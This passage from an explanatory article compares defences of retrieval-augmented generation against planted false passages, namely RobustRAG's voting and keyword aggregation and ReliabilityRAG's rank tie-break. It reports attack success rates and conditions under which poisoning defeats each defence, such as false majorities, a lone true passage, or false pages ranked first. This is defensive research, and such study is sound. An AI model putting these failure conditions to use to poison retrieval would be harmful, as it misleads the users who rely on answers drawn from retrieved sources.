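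If the attacker also replaced the passage that gave no answer, "1950" could tie the leading answer at five votes each. The guarantee therefore holds only when the leading answer's margin among the true passages exceeds the number of false passages.

Written answers are harder to count because "1940" and "in November 1940" should be treated as the same answer. One version of RobustRAG counts how many answers contain each keyword, then has the model write a final answer from the common keywords without seeing the passages again. Another version adds up the next-token probabilities from all the passages. This resembles BERAG, but each passage can add at most 1 to a token's total, so F could not gain 93 percent of the influence.

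Xiang and colleagues calculated the share of questions for which the answer was certain to stay correct when one of ten passages was false, whatever the attacker wrote. For Mistral 7B on RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, the share was 71 percent for multiple-choice questions and 38 percent for questions with short written answers. Ordinary RAG has no such guarantee for any question.

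Performance against an actual attack was better, since a real passage is rarely the worst one possible. A planted passage that repeated its false claim ten times succeeded on 80 percent of the written RealtimeQA questions with ordinary RAG and 15 percent with the keyword method. Accuracy rose from 16 to 72 percent, so most of the prevented false answers became correct ones, unlike with masking. Each test used only 100 questions, and the models are several generations old.

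RobustRAG needs more useful true passages than false ones. When half of the passages were false, its robustness guarantee disappeared completely. The guarantee would also fail if only one true passage contained the answer and the attacker planted a false one. Questions that require facts from several passages are also a problem, because no single passage is enough to answer them. Xiang and colleagues didn't test any questions of this kind. Reading passages in groups would help, but one false passage could then spoil a whole group. On question answering, RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG.

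### Using rank to break ties

Xiang and colleagues ignore rank when deciding which passages to believe, because an attacker can manipulate it. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, argue that rank should count, because search engines have spent decades fighting manipulation and a false page should therefore be harder to place at the top of the results than at the bottom.

One system first has the model answer from each document separately, and a second model checks which answers contradict each other. The system then looks for the largest set of documents whose answers are all compatible and gives only those to the model for the final answer. If two sets are equally large, it chooses the one with the higher-ranked documents.

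When F ranks first and A to D rank below it, the largest compatible set is A to D, so the system drops F. If the search returned only F and A, each would form a set of one, and the system would choose F because it ranks higher.

Shen and colleagues prove that, for long lists, the chosen set is very likely to contain no false documents if at most a fifth of the listed documents are false and the second model rarely misjudges contradictions. If that model never misjudged them, the method would work whenever fewer than half of the documents were false. They tested the method on planted falsehoods and hidden instructions, and report that it resisted attacks better than earlier methods.

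The tie-break helps only if false documents usually rank below true ones. That may be true of some web searches, but in Luo and Chen's shopping searches, pages from sites where anyone can post were most common at rank 1. The false passages that Su and colleagues planted also often ranked first. In systems like these, breaking ties by rank would often favor the false passage.
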